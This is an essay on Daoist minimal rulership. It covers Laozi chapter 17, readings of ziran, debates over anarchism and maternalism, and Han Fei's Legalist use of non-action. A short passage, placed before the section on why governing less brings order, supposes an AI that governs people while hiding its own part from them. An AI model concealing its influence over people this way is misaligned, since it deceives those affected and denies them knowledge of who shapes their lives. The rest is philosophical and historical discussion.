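# Daoist minimal rulership and the idea of an AI that governs by not interfering

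## The ruler whose people barely know he exists

The *Laozi*, also known as the *Daodejing* or "Classic of the Way and Virtue", is a short Chinese work on how to live and how to rule. It has about five thousand characters in 81 chapters, and tradition ascribes it to a sage named Laozi, "the Old Master". Many of the chapters address rulers, and most of the advice is to hold back. Chapter 17 ranks rulers by how their people regard them. The highest is one the people hardly notice, and when his work is done, they say it happened by itself. People discussing artificial intelligence have recently taken up this ruler when asking how much a very capable system should do on people's behalf. The chapter's bearing on that question depends on what it means, and specialists disagree about that, even about the grammar of its last three characters.

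### The text and its first readers

Nobody knows who wrote the *Laozi*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it, people probably began writing down sayings ascribed to the Old Master in the second half of the fifth century BCE, competing collections merged during the fourth, and the text was fairly stable by the middle of the third. This was the Warring States period (about 480–221 BCE), when the Zhou kings had lost control, their former vassals fought larger and more frequent wars, and thinkers competed to persuade rulers that they knew how to restore order. Few people outside the ruling class had access to written texts, which helps to explain why so much of the book's advice is for kings.

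In *Daodejing*, a translation for students, Eno (2010) says that Laozi never existed and that several very different writers and editors put the book together over perhaps a century. He also doubts that a consistent philosophy lies behind it. The encyclopedia entry leaves more room for a real teacher called Lao Dan, and for compilers who chose and arranged their material with some care. The difference matters for chapter 17 because almost everyone who interprets it relies on other chapters. If Eno is right, those chapters are a less reliable guide to its meaning than they seem.

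The oldest surviving copy of the *Laozi* comes from a tomb at Guodian, in Hubei province, that archaeologists excavated in 1993. Scholars usually date the tomb to around 300 BCE. Its bamboo slips include about 2,000 characters of *Laozi* material in three groups. The smallest group includes chapter 17, so the barely noticed ruler is not a late addition. *《老子》對於儒學的批判*, Ikeda Tomohisa's study of the book's criticism of Confucianism, places the Guodian text at the end of the Warring States period, which would make it decades younger. A tomb at Mawangdui, in Hunan, sealed in 168 BCE, held two silk manuscripts with all the chapters of the present book, but with its two halves in reverse order. Most translations still follow the received text, which came down with the commentaries of Wang Bi, a philosopher of the third century CE, and Heshang Gong, a legendary master who lived by a river.

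### Dao, wu wei, ziran and the sage

*Dao* means a road or way, and by extension the right way to do something. In the *Laozi* it is also the source of everything and cannot be named. Heshang Gong's commentary treats it as a real power that creates and sustains the cosmos, while Wang Bi took it to be what the existence of things presupposes, and not itself a thing of any kind. How the dao works matters more for politics. According to chapter 51, it gives things life and nourishes them without owning or controlling them, and a good ruler does the same for his people.

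This way of working is called *wu wei*, or "non-action". In government, it means ruling without forcing people or interfering needlessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains it mainly by contrast with action driven by self-serving desire, which in politics includes aggressive war, cruel punishment and heavy taxes. Wu wei does not mean doing nothing, and it does not entirely rule out even fighting.

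*Ziran* combines *zi*, "self", and *ran*, "so", and means "so of itself". It describes things or people that develop without anyone commanding them. Modern Chinese uses the same word for "nature", but O'Neill (2026), in *Natural but not ziran*, warns against reading that sense back into the *Laozi*, since translators began to equate the two only around the end of the nineteenth century. He points out that storms are natural, yet in chapter 23 a whirlwind that blows itself out before noon is a warning to rulers who issue sudden bursts of orders.

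In the *Laozi*, the *sage* (*shengren*) lives in accordance with the dao and wants little. Every school of early Chinese thought had its sages, and the Confucian ones were models of cultivated virtue. The sage of the *Laozi* is very often a ruler, hence the term *sage-ruler*. A sage-ruler keeps desires, commands and displays of power to a minimum.

### Chapter 17, line by line

The chapter opens with "the highest" and leaves the reader to supply the word "ruler". In *The Tao Te Ching*, Henricks's (2000) translation of the Guodian slips, the people under the very best rulers "simply know they are there". They know that somebody rules them but, in O'Neill's gloss, are unaware of what he is doing. Readers easily confuse this figure with a secret ruler, whose existence is also hidden.

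The rulers whom people love and praise come second, and the Guodian slips suggest a reason for this odd placement. In the slips, chapters 17 and 18 form a single chapter, and a "therefore" connects the ranking to the claim that "humanity" and "righteousness", two central Confucian virtues, appear only once people have rejected the Great Way. A bamboo copy now at Peking University, probably from the second or early first century BCE, also runs chapters 17 to 19 together. On this reading, love and praise are signs of decline, because people praise a ruler's kindness when kindness has become remarkable. In a healthy state, goodness would be too ordinary to attract comment. The received text has a chapter break here and lacks the "therefore", so readers can easily miss the connection.

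The ruler whom people fear ranks below the one they love, and the one they insult and despise comes last. The text gives no reason for placing fear above contempt, but presumably a feared ruler can still keep order and one whom people openly mock cannot. The ranking depends on how each ruler's rule looks and feels to the people under it, not on how much the ruler gets done.

The next line is a terse one about *xin*, which can mean trust, trustworthiness or good faith, and the Chinese does not specify whose. Eno translates it as "Insufficient faith above, unfaithfulness below", so that the ruler's bad faith causes bad faith in his subjects. In Henricks's translation, insufficient trust meets with "no trust in return", which also fits a ruler who does not trust his people and so loses their trust in him. The wording supports either reading, but the second suits the chapter rather well, because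 a ruler who distrusts people will want to supervise them, and they will notice the supervision.

The best ruler is also sparing with words. *Ziran and Continuous Orderly Transformation* (2025) takes "words" to mean political commands. On that reading, the line is about issuing few decrees rather than about temperament. Chapter 23 supports this, since it also puts sparse speech next to ziran. The copies differ over the word that introduces the line. Eno, following the received text, calls the ruler "far off", while Henricks, following the slips, calls rulers "hesitant". A hesitant ruler may be close at hand but careful about what he says.

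### Three characters, several claims

When the work is done, the people say only *wo ziran*, which is "I" or "we" followed by "self-so". The phrase has no action verb and no tense, so translators have to decide what kind of statement it is, and each choice implies something different about what the ruler did.

Henricks translates the people's comment as "These things happened all on their own!", which makes events the subject instead of "we". In the line before, his rulers "complete their affairs and finish their tasks", and he introduces the comment with "yet", so the rulers did the work and the people are mistaken about it. That "yet" is partly the translator's choice. The Chinese Text Project's *郭店*, an online transcription of the slips, has the conjunction *er* here, which can equally mean "and". With "and", the people may simply be reporting how things went.

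In Eno's version the people all claim the achievement as their own, declaring, "We did it of ourselves." Eno leaves open who completed the task, so the claim could be true or false. The people may have done the work themselves, while the ruler left them room and perhaps kept the peace. Or the ruler may have done it and let them take the credit.

*Ziran and Continuous Orderly Transformation* translates the people's remark as "we are spontaneously like this", which describes how they live. It need not be a claim about who dug the canals or stored the grain. On this account, the ruler restrained his commands so that an order already present in the people's lives could unfold. He might have done a great deal of other work without making their remark untrue.

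O'Neill adapts Hans-Georg Moeller's translation to read "It happens to us 'self-so'". In this version, the people neither cause the result nor merely watch it. Their lives go well, and they don't feel anyone pushing them.

The Heshang Gong commentary gives the ruler the largest role of all. It explains that the people do not know of their ruler's abundant virtue and suppose that they are this way by themselves. They really are content, but because of a ruler whose influence they cannot see. On this reading, people who say "It happened by itself" do not know the cause, whereas in the 2025 article they are closer to describing their own freedom.

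The three characters alone are not enough to choose between these versions. At most, the grammar is evidence against dropping the "we", as Henricks's wording does, though his reading of the previous line could still be right.

### Whose ziran?

The translations reflect a disagreement about what ziran belongs to. The 2025 article sorts recent scholars into three camps. Some attribute it to the people and "all things", some to the dao and the sage who embodies it, and some to all of these. The article defends the first view by examining all five chapters in which the word occurs (17, 23, 25, 51 and 64).

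Its best evidence is chapter 64, which explicitly attributes ziran to all things, since the sage helps them follow their own ziran and does not dare to act on them. In chapter 51 the dao nourishes things without commanding them, which the article compares with chapter 32, where the people become harmonious without being given orders. In chapter 17 the people use the word themselves. A reader of the received text could still object that its verb, *wei*, can mean "call" as well as "say", so the people might be calling the ruler self-so, and the "me" would be the ruler. The Guodian slips weaken this objection because they use *yue*, the ordinary verb for introducing someone's own words.

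Chapter 25 is the difficult case because humans model themselves on the earth, the earth on heaven, heaven on the dao, and the dao on ziran, yet it is unclear how the dao can follow anything if it is supreme. The 2025 article recounts a Tang dynasty debate in which a Buddhist monk put this problem to a Daoist, who replied that the dao simply is ziran. The monk said that ziran must then equally follow the dao. The Daoist would not accept this, and the monk concluded that the two could not be identical.

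O'Neill reports that the most common reading today is close to the Daoist's: the dao has no model except its own unfolding. Heshang Gong's commentary likewise makes ziran the dao's own nature. On the alternative reading, the dao follows the ziran *of things*. The 2025 article argues that this does not demote the dao, since in chapter 34 the dao is great precisely because it does not act as lord over what it has produced. Wang Zhongjiang (2020), in *出土文献与先秦自然宇宙观重审*, a study of early Chinese cosmology in the light of excavated manuscripts, develops the same division of labour into a general scheme in which the dao practises non-action and things are so of themselves, just as the sage practises non-action and the people are so of themselves. Wang describes the dao's influence as a "weak" force.

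The first camp seems to have the better case on chapter 17. The question remains open for chapter 25, and appealing to the oldest text does not settle it, because the Guodian slips contain chapters 17, 25 and 64.

Zheng Kai (2021), in *《老子》新知*, finds two lines of political thought in the *Laozi*. The first starts from the dao's position above things, as master over mastered and one over many, and leads to concentrating power in the monarch. The second starts from the pairing of non-action with ziran and leads to quiet government that lets the people rest. The barely noticed ruler fits either line, because he may have little power over people's lives or so much that he seldom needs to show it.

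The ruler still has work to do even if ziran belongs to the people. The philosopher Lao Sze-kwang objected that doctrines of naturalness provide no way to identify what is unnatural, since deceit also grows out of natural abilities. The 2025 article responds that ziran implies order, so it excludes excessive desires and gives the sage a standard for curbing them. Chapter 37 supports this reading, since the ruler there promises to press down any desires that arise. The reading meets Lao's objection, but it requires somebody to judge which desires are excessive, and the people who say "we are like this of ourselves" may be living with the results of that judgement.

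### Why the image has been applied to AI

The kings whom the *Laozi*'s compilers addressed could not have interfered everywhere, because they depended on officials and messengers who were slow, expensive and missed a great deal. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, might have no such limits. The same could become largely true of an AI-assisted state, a human government that uses AI to draft, apply, enforce or remove rules. If a system can intervene in every quarrel and correct every mistake, how little it should do becomes a matter of choice, no longer largely settled by distance and cost. That makes the old image of the ruler relevant to AI, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has even imagined a Daoist superintelligence. The people's remark would still be ambiguous. People living under such a system might say that they had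 managed by themselves because they had, or because the system had hidden its part from them.

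## Why governing less is supposed to bring order

The ruler in chapter 17 holds back and the people's lives go well. No single passage of the *Laozi* explains why the one should lead to the other, but readers can piece an argument together from chapters 3, 37, 48, 57, 60, 64 and 75. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Prohibitions, honours and clever policies tend to produce the conduct that rulers want to prevent.
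2. The desires of rulers, and the taxes that pay for them, cause much of the disorder that rulers complain about.
3. People whom nobody disturbs settle into an order of their own.
4. So a ruler who wants order should act less.

The *Laozi* argues for governing less because of its results. *State Maternalism* (Flavel and Hall, 2020), a study of the book's politics, points out that the *Laozi* rejects heavy control because it makes rule unstable, and not necessarily because people have a right to be left alone. If coercion worked, the argument would give a ruler no reason to avoid it. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether its premises are true, and the chapters support them with sayings and images rather than cases.

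### Rules that provoke what they forbid

According to chapter 57, the more prohibitions there are, the poorer the people become, and the more prominent the laws, the more thieves there are. Chapter 3 supplies a mechanism. If the ruler honours people of talent, others start competing for the honour, and if he prizes rare goods, people start stealing them. This is plausible for honours and luxuries. An honour is worth having partly because most people lack it, so every new one creates more losers than winners. It is harder to see how the mechanism would work for ordinary law, since a ban on stealing grain does not make anyone want grain more.

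The best-known attack on legislation in the *Laozi* could be a later change. Where the received text of chapter 57 has "laws and statutes", the Guodian slips, the oldest copy, have *fawu*, which Heshang Gong's commentary explains as fine goods. If *fawu* means fine goods, the line repeats chapter 3's point that displaying treasures leads people to steal. Both versions include the line about prohibitions, so the general complaint against restriction remains.

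Even in the received wording, "the more laws, the more thieves" is only a correlation. Rulers pass laws because theft has risen, and a new law can increase the number of thieves by making more acts count as theft. Testing the claim would require comparing a state before and after a change in its laws, with little else changing and the same definition of theft throughout. It would also matter whether theft fell once the ruler stopped interfering, since people who have learned to want rare goods may go on wanting them.

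Chapter 65 extends the complaint to cleverness. The people are hard to govern because they have too much of it, and a ruler who governs by cleverness harms the state. Presumably the idea is that subjects learn to get around each new scheme and the ruler then devises another. Chapter 60 compares governing a large state to cooking a small fish. The usual explanation is that the fish falls apart if the cook keeps turning it.

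### The ruler's appetites

In chapter 75, the people go hungry because their rulers eat too much of the grain tax. They are hard to govern because their rulers keep interfering, and they take death lightly because their rulers are so intent on living well. In chapter 53, the court is splendid while the fields are full of weeds and the granaries are empty. *Explorations in Authority in the Daodejing* (2018), which reads the book alongside the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, finds no passage in which material benefits flow down from the rulers to the commoners. In chapter 77, this upward flow of wealth reverses the way of heaven, which takes from those with too much and gives to those with too little.

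This is probably the strongest premise. Farmers who give up grain in taxes have less to eat, and hungry people have little to lose by stealing or rebelling, so threatening them with death does little to deter them. One could test the premise by comparing unrest in districts with similar harvests but different taxes. If unrest followed drought regardless of the tax rate, the premise would be doubtful.

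However, rulers tax for defence as well as to live well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also traces war to self-serving desire, which may explain an aggressor, but a king with aggressive neighbours needs grain for his soldiers too. Armies grew about tenfold during the Warring States period, according to *Explorations in Authority*. Qin, which relied heavily on law and punishment, had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE, but its dynasty fell in 207. Defenders of the *Laozi* can point to the fall and critics to the conquest, so this single case doesn't settle much.

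### People left to themselves

In chapter 57 of the *Daodejing*, the sage says that when he does not act, the people transform themselves; when he keeps still, they correct themselves; when he does not meddle, they grow rich; and when he has no desires, they become simple. The argument depends most on this premise that people left alone will order themselves, and not everyone in early China accepted it. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, thought that people who followed their inborn dispositions would end up in disorder.

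To decide between them, one might compare violence and poverty in communities that governments barely reached with those of their neighbours. The results would be hard to interpret, because barely governed communities also tend to be small, and their members know one another and have few luxuries to fight over. The ideal state in chapter 80 is also a small country with few people. But chapter 60 is about a large state, and chapter 29 is about "all under heaven", a scope that Wang Yiming (2022), in *From Noncoercive Action to Shapelessness*, considers a distinctive feature of Daoist political thought. Chapter 80 is the book's most detailed picture of order, but because it describes a small country, it is poor evidence for the book's claims about large states.

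Chapter 37 raises a further difficulty, because the ruler has to press down desires that arise after the people have transformed themselves. The scholar Ikeda Tomohisa concludes that self-transformation has an excessive and potentially dangerous side. *Ziran and Continuous Orderly Transformation*, also by Wang Yiming, replies that the chapter ends with the world settling of itself, free of such desires, and that only this counts as ziran in the full sense. Wang may be right about the word, but the people still needed help to reach that state. The premise should probably be the more modest and believable claim that people settle into order if the ruler stops provoking them and also calms the desires that arise anyway.

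If some kinds of interference do harm, a ruler should stop those, but it does not follow that less interference is always better. Chapter 48 makes the much stronger claim that when one does nothing, nothing remains undone. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the chapters in which the ruler still has work to do.

### What the sage-ruler still does

According to chapter 3, the sage governs by emptying people's minds, filling their bellies, weakening their wills and strengthening their bones. Filling bellies might mean handing out food, but a ruler could also do this by taking less grain. Weakening wills is usually understood as reducing ambition, which the ruler does at least partly by giving people less to be ambitious about.

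In chapter 37 the ruler settles desires with the "nameless uncarved block". The block (*pu*) is plain wood that has not yet been carved into something with a name, and it is the book's image of simplicity. How it settles desires is unclear. Wang Yiming notes that chapter 32 describes the dao itself in these terms, and infers that the ruler calms people by keeping to non-action himself. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, the sage in Heshang Gong's commentary relies on both personal example and policies that keep desire from becoming excessive. Neither account explains what the ruler does if people see his example and still want things.

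The best short description of the ruler's job is the line in chapter 64 of the Daodejing about helping things without daring to act on them. The Guodian slips contain two versions of this line, evidently from different sources, with an important difference: in one the sage *does not dare* to act, and in the other he *cannot*. If he cannot, the limit is in the nature of things, and a ruler can no more live people's lives for them than a gardener can grow for a plant. If he does not dare, he could try but holds back.

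The same chapter recommends dealing with trouble before it appears or while it is still small, and being as careful at the end of a task as at the beginning. O'Neill argues that the sage moves opposite to the people, returning and stopping where they expand, and so rejects readings of the *Laozi* as simple laissez-faire. Stopping things early takes little force, but the ruler must pay close attention and be able to tell where things are heading.

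The ruler still has to act, since he must calm desires and catch trouble early. But he mostly changes what people eat, see and compete for, without telling them what to do. The end of chapter 3 is an exception, because there he makes sure that clever people "do not dare" to act, and it is difficult to see how he could do that unless they had reason to fear him.

### Keeping the people without knowledge

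In chapter 3 the ruler also constantly keeps the people without knowledge or desire. In chapter 65 the ancient masters of the dao kept the people *yu*, a word that normally means "stupid", rather than enlightening them. Chapter 80 has the people go back to keeping records with knotted cords and leave their boats and carriages unused. They can hear the dogs and roosters of the next country, yet they grow old and die without visiting it.

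None of these chapters is among the Guodian slips, although chapters 37, 48, 57 and 64 are there at least in part. The missing chapters may have been added later to a gentler core. But their absence is weak evidence of this, because the slips could be a selection from a longer text. The book that people read for two thousand years included these chapters.

The obvious charge is that the ruler manipulates his subjects, making them easy to rule by keeping them from knowing what they might want. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry allows that chapter 65 may mean what it seems to mean, and remarks that such advice would not have been extraordinary. The grammar of chapter 3 also supports the charge. The verb *shi*, "to cause" or "to make", occurs five times in that short chapter, each time for something the ruler causes in other people. Flavel and Hall add that the sage often manages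 the people without their knowledge, and that his method involves some concealment.

Wang Yiming's reply begins with the first half of chapter 3. Its advice not to honour the worthy, prize rare goods or display desirable things is addressed to the ruler and criticises his existing policy. Promoting "the worthy" imposes one standard of merit on everybody, so people with other abilities seem useless. The sage of chapter 27, by contrast, abandons nobody, and in chapter 49 he has no fixed mind of his own and takes the people's mind as his. Wang's later article reads chapter 12 in the same way. The chapter says that the five colours, notes and flavours blind people, deafen them and dull their taste. The historian Du Zhengsheng has connected these apparently ordinary indulgences with the ritual system through which the Zhou nobility regulated society. On that reading, the ruler has disordered the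 people's senses and should stop.

O'Neill translates *yu* in chapter 65 as "simple" and compares it to the uncarved block. The strongest support for this is in chapter 20, where the speaker, usually taken to be the sage, uses the same word to say that he has the mind of a fool. Chapter 65 also warns the ruler against his own cleverness, so the book's ideal of simplicity applies to him as well as to the people.

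The reply works well for the policies that the ruler gives up. It is less convincing for the second half of chapter 3, where he acts on other people's minds and wills, even if indirectly. The ruler and the people are also in different positions when both are "foolish", because the sage has considered learning and ambition and rejected them, while the people never get to decide.

Chapter 80 raises the same problem more gently. Its people enjoy their food, clothes, homes and customs, so the chapter does not reject all desire. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry attributes their simplicity to contentment rather than to a deliberate rejection of technology. That contentment may well be real, but nobody has been to the next village, so it is hard to know how much of it would last if they went.

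### Which desires are natural?

A ruler who calms some desires and leaves others alone must be able to tell them apart. The title of a 2009 article by Bai, on the reading list for the History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps podcast episode on non-action, *Easy Does It*, translates wu wei as ruling "without taking unnatural actions". If wu wei means this, Lao Sze-kwang's objection applies to the ruler as well as to his subjects, because it is unclear which actions he should avoid or which of their desires he should discourage.

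Wang Yiming argued in 2025 that things follow their ziran when they keep changing in an orderly way, and depart from it when they cling to one state. In chapter 29, what leads comes to follow and what is strong becomes weak, and the short-lived whirlwind of chapter 23 fits the same pattern. Chapter 39 is harder to reconcile with this view, because translators often take it to mean that heaven must stay clear or split apart, which would make clinging to a state essential. Wang follows the Heshang Gong commentary, in which heaven would split if it wanted to be clear *without end*. On this reading, a disorderly desire is a desire to hold on to something past its time. Honouring the worthy is an example, because it is an attempt to keep some people permanently at the top.

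This criterion counts against hoarding, hereditary privilege and a ruler's wish to keep his throne for ever. It is less useful in ordinary cases. A young woman who wants to leave the village described in chapter 80 could be clinging to an ambition, or she could be changing as living things do. Her neighbours, who want their customs to stay as they are, seem to be the ones clinging, though the chapter holds them up as the ideal. Wang could answer that the villagers continue to be born, grow up and die, so the orderly change goes on. But almost any stable society, even a harsh one, would pass that test.

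Wang's account is also somewhat circular. Wang counts whatever non-coercive rule achieves as ziran, and identifies non-coercive rule partly by whether it lets ziran happen. The account is therefore little help to someone who doubts that a particular ruler is non-coercive.

So the answer does let the ruler decide which desires count, as Wang fairly openly acknowledges. On his account, a ruler is indispensable because someone must discern whether people are in accord with their ziran and rectify their disorderly desires. The criterion usefully limits the reasons the ruler may give, but the people have no part in applying it. In chapter 49 the sage takes the people's mind as his own, but the chapter does not explain how he learns what is on their mind or what happens when they disagree with his reading of it.

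### Is this anarchism?

Why does the book keep a ruler if rulers cause so much trouble? Roger Ames argued in 1983 that Daoist political philosophy is essentially a form of anarchism. Flavel and Hall set out the four conditions he used: a metaphysical basis for individual freedom, a rejection of coercive authority, the idea of a future society without such authority, and a method for getting there. Ames thinks Daoism meets all four, with some qualifications. He compares society to an organism in which the ruler coordinates what people already do rather than directing it, and he cites the sage of chapter 49, who has no fixed mind.

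Ames relies on the *Huainanzi*, a compendium of the second century BCE, for the practical method, which weakens his case as a reading of the *Laozi* alone. Flavel and Hall also observe that the personal realisation discussed in the *Laozi* is nearly always the ruler's. In chapter 49, the sages also treat the common people as children, which is hard to reconcile with an anarchist reading.

In a 2012 book on Daoism and anarchism, John Rapp instead started with Daoists of the Wei and Jin dynasties, in the third to fifth centuries CE, who openly rejected government, and then worked backwards to the classics. He argued that these later Daoists only highlighted what the classics already contained. They may have been good readers, but they lived some five hundred years after the Guodian tomb, and the dispute is over whether they highlighted the older view or changed it.

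Feldt (2010), in *Governing Through the Dao*, rejects the anarchist reading's assumption that a ruler cannot exercise coercive authority through wu wei. According to Flavel and Hall, he first points out that the *Laozi* never calls rulers illegitimate, though it could have, and keeps advising a single ruler to interfere less. He then argues that ruling someone requires, by definition, the ability to force them when necessary. The sage can remain personally passive because ministers run the state day to day, while he keeps ultimate control.

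The first of these points seems to rule out calling the book anarchist in the usual sense, and Stamatov (2014), in *The Laozi and Anarchism*, also concludes that it does not completely conform to Western anarchism. *Explorations in Authority* tries to keep the sage "just this side of anarchy" by arguing that he is not a king and holds no office. But chapter 3 of the *Laozi* describes "the sage's governing", and the article accepts that the people who took over the written text read the sage as a ruler, though it treats this as a later reading imposed on older teachings about cultivating the body.

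Feldt's argument from the definition of ruling is less convincing. People sometimes obey an elder or a teacher who cannot force them, so authority without force is at least conceivable. Flavel and Hall object that the *Laozi* celebrates such a ruler, for example in chapter 10, where the sage lets things grow without commanding them. They add that no passage shows ministers coercing people for the sage, and that Feldt has to support this part of his reading with fragments ascribed to another thinker, Shen Dao. They call the sage's rule "maternalism", a kind of paternalism in which the ruler nourishes people and arranges their surroundings, often behind the scenes, without openly controlling them.

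Their reading fits more of the text than either anarchism or Feldt's passive autocrat, but it does not show that the sage has no force available. The state in chapter 80 owns armour and weapons, although it never displays them. Flavel and Hall reply, plausibly, that these concern neighbouring states. Chapter 74 is harder to answer. It questions whether threats of death work and warns against taking over the executioner's job, but the warning presupposes an executioner, even if many commentators identify him with heaven. As long as everyone cooperates, a ruler with no means of coercion looks the same as one who has them but doesn't use them. The two would differ when somebody refused to cooperate, and the *Laozi* says very little about that.

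## Non-action as hidden control in Legalist thought

Another group of Warring States writers, whom historians call Legalists, held that a quiet ruler deals with people who refuse to cooperate by keeping reward and punishment in his own hands and doing very little else. Han Fei (c. 280–233 BCE), a prince of the small state of Han, gave the fullest account of this in the *Han Feizi*, a book of 55 chapters on how rulers keep power. His ideal ruler is empty and still, practises wu wei and lets affairs settle themselves, while secretly watching his ministers and never letting them know what he wants.

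In *Han Feizi*, the translator Burton Watson explains why the Legalists shared the Daoists' language. Confucians described the good ruler in moral and religious terms, but the Legalists rejected both morality and religion as guides to politics. They needed another way to glorify a king, so they borrowed the figure of the Daoist sage. They turned the sage's absolute understanding into the king's absolute power, and his withdrawal from the world into the king's withdrawal into his palace. If Watson is right, the Legalists adopted the Daoists' vocabulary without most of their philosophy. A rival explanation is that non-action was from early on a technique of government, which the *Laozi* itself took over.

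### Creel's two kinds of non-action

In *What Is Taoism?*, Creel (1982) distinguished "contemplative" from "purposive" Daoism. Contemplative Daoists practise non-action because they have no wish to take part in human affairs. Creel found this attitude mainly in the *Zhuangzi*, whose sages prefer to stay out of office. In purposive Daoism, non-action is a way to gain control over others. *What is Daoism?* (2015), a collection of extracts, reproduces Creel's account of how the purposive kind could grow out of the contemplative. Someone who wants nothing is calm, and a calm person has an advantage over harried ones, so an ambitious reader might cultivate calm "as a means to power". Creel classed much of the *Laozi*'s political advice as purposive. On his view, then, the sage-ruler was already a kind of controller before the Legalists adopted the figure.

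Creel also proposed a source for the purposive kind, Shen Buhai, a chancellor of Han who died in 337 BCE. According to the historian Sima Qian's biography of Shen, in the Chinese Text Project's *Lao Zi Han Fei Lie Zhuan*, he began as a minor official in the conquered state of Zheng and served Marquis Zhao of Han for fifteen years, during which nobody dared to invade. Sima Qian traces Shen's teaching to Huang-Lao, the current that joined Laozi's non-action to law and administration. Creel reversed the direction of influence. Sima Qian was writing more than two centuries after Shen's death and may have projected a school of his own time backwards.

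Fewer than three dozen fragments of Shen's own book survive. In one, the ruler is like a mirror, which does nothing while beauty and ugliness appear in it, or like a scale, which does nothing while the weight of things becomes clear. The images are close to the *Laozi* in tone, but they describe a way of finding out about other people. Shen's ruler needs one because a minister who restricts what the ruler sees and hears can take the state from him.

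Creel's argument that Shen came first depended heavily on a late date for the *Laozi*. The Guodian slips, found after he wrote, weakened that argument by showing that chapters recommending non-action were in circulation by about 300 BCE. That is still a few decades after Shen died, so the slips don't settle the order. The *Analects* of Confucius also contains a remark that the legendary king Shun ruled by doing nothing except facing south in the proper position. Slingerland's *Effortless Action* (2013) treats wu wei as an ideal that Confucians and Daoists shared, a state of acting spontaneously yet in harmony with the Way. If the ideal is that old, Shen could not have invented it, though he could have turned it into an administrative procedure. Roger Ames regards attempts to trace its origin as strained speculation, and on present evidence he is probably right.

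Creel's distinction is useful whoever came first, but the sage-ruler doesn't fit neatly into it. He takes an interest in ruling, so he is not contemplative, but if the *Laozi* is sincere, he doesn't want control for its own sake either. Classifying non-action by motive also requires knowing the ruler's motive, which Han Fei advises rulers to hide from everyone.

### How Han Fei's ruler gets things done

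Han Fei was responding to the problem that no king could supervise all the appointed officials who had replaced hereditary nobles in the large states. In chapter 6 of the *Han Feizi*, a ruler who tries to check every office himself runs out of time. Worse, his subordinates tidy up whatever he inspects before he sees it.

The ruler begins by hiding his likes and dislikes. Chapter 7, *The Two Handles*, gives examples of what happens when he shows them. King Ling of Chu liked slim waists, and his state filled with half-starved people. Duke Huan of Qi liked unusual food, and his cook Yiya served him the steamed head of Yiya's own son. Once officials know what pleases the ruler, they will pretend to have it, and he can no longer tell the able from the worthless. The argument holds up fairly well without the cynicism about officials, since an examiner who reveals which answer she favours will learn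 less about what candidates think.

Next, the ruler lets the ministers come forward with proposals and listens as if too drunk to follow. He gives each one a task based on what that minister has said he can do. He appoints one man to each office and, according to chapter 5, keeps officials from talking to each other, presumably so that they cannot agree on a story.

The ruler then compares the result with the proposal. Han Fei calls this *xing-ming*, literally "forms and names". The name is a minister's title or stated undertaking, and the form is what he actually did. The ruler rewards him if the two match and punishes him if they don't, even when he has done more than he promised. Han Fei says explicitly that the ruler objects to the discrepancy, not to great accomplishments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* repeats the sinologist Paul Goldin's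 comparison with a modern call for bids. A contractor who regularly promises little and delivers a lot has been concealing what he can do, so nobody can plan for what he will deliver.

Reward and punishment are the "two handles" of government, and the ruler must never lend them out. Duke Jian of Qi let his minister Tian Chang distribute stipends and grain, so people became grateful to Tian Chang, who had the duke assassinated in 481 BCE. But the ruler should not appear to choose whom to reward or punish. Rewards and punishments follow from the match or mismatch, so in the words of chapter 8, "each man brings them upon himself". Here the language comes closest to ziran, with names defining themselves, affairs settling themselves, and people raising or lowering their own station. The same chapter also mentions, less prominently, that the ruler has provided the rules and yardsticks, so the commands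 are already built into the arrangement and nobody has to issue further ones.

Finally, Han Fei's ruler takes the credit for his ministers' work, which they could not safely claim as their own. They bear the blame for mistakes, so his reputation never suffers, and a ruler with no wisdom of his own can pass as the corrector of the wise. This clearly differs from the *Laozi*, where the sage completes his work and does not claim it (chapters 2 and 77), and the people speak of what happened as their own doing (chapter 17).

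In chapter 5 of the *Han Feizi*, the ruler rests in non-action above, and "below his ministers tremble with fear". Chapter 17 of the *Laozi* ranks a feared ruler third out of four, and he would rank no higher if he stayed hidden in his palace.

### The keeper of the hat

Marquis Zhao of Han, whom Shen Buhai served, once got drunk and fell asleep. The keeper of the royal hat saw that he was cold and laid a robe over him. The marquis woke up pleased and asked who had covered him. When he heard the answer, he punished the keeper of the robe for failing in his duty and the keeper of the hat for going beyond his.

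Han Fei tells the story with approval. He grants that the marquis disliked the cold, but thinks officials taking over each other's duties are more dangerous than a chill. His view has some merit. If the marquis had rewarded the hat-keeper, everyone at court would have learned that small personal kindnesses are rewarded, and the next man to approach him while he slept might have had a knife. Clear duties also show who has failed. If the marquis had simply enjoyed the robe, he might not have noticed the robe-keeper's absence.

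The rule's drawbacks are just as clear. On the next cold night, only the keeper of the robe will cover the sleeping ruler. An official who sees smoke coming from a granary in someone else's charge has the same reason not to act, though more is at stake. The rule makes the state depend on whoever drew up the list of duties to have foreseen every situation.

Nobody ordered the hat-keeper to cover the marquis. He did it because he noticed that the man was cold, which makes it a very good example of what the *Laozi* describes as people acting "of themselves". According to chapter 8 of the *Han Feizi*, the ruler leaves people to do things by themselves, but the marquis punished the hat-keeper for doing so. For Han Fei, "by themselves" means without supervision, inside a role that the ruler has already defined. The people in the *Laozi* need no such role, at least in the chapters where they transform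 and correct themselves.

### Commentaries on the *Laozi*

Chapters 20 and 21 of the *Han Feizi* are the earliest known commentaries on the *Laozi*, but Han Fei may not have written either. Watson thinks Qin or early Han scholars probably wrote them, and Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, leaves them out of his account of Han Fei's thought because scholars disagree so sharply about their origin. The chapters are better evidence of how people with Legalist interests could read the *Laozi* than of what Han Fei believed.

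Chapter 20's commentary on the *Laozi* is often perceptive. It warns that people who deliberately try to be empty and inactive are still controlled by the idea of being empty. That would be an effective criticism of Han Fei's own ruler, who has to work hard at looking idle. The chapter also reads the saying about cooking a small fish as advice against changing the laws too often, because frequent changes make people suffer. The *Laozi* does not mention changing laws there, but anyone who accepted its advice and had a legal code to run might reasonably reach this conclusion, so it seems fair to call it a development of the text.

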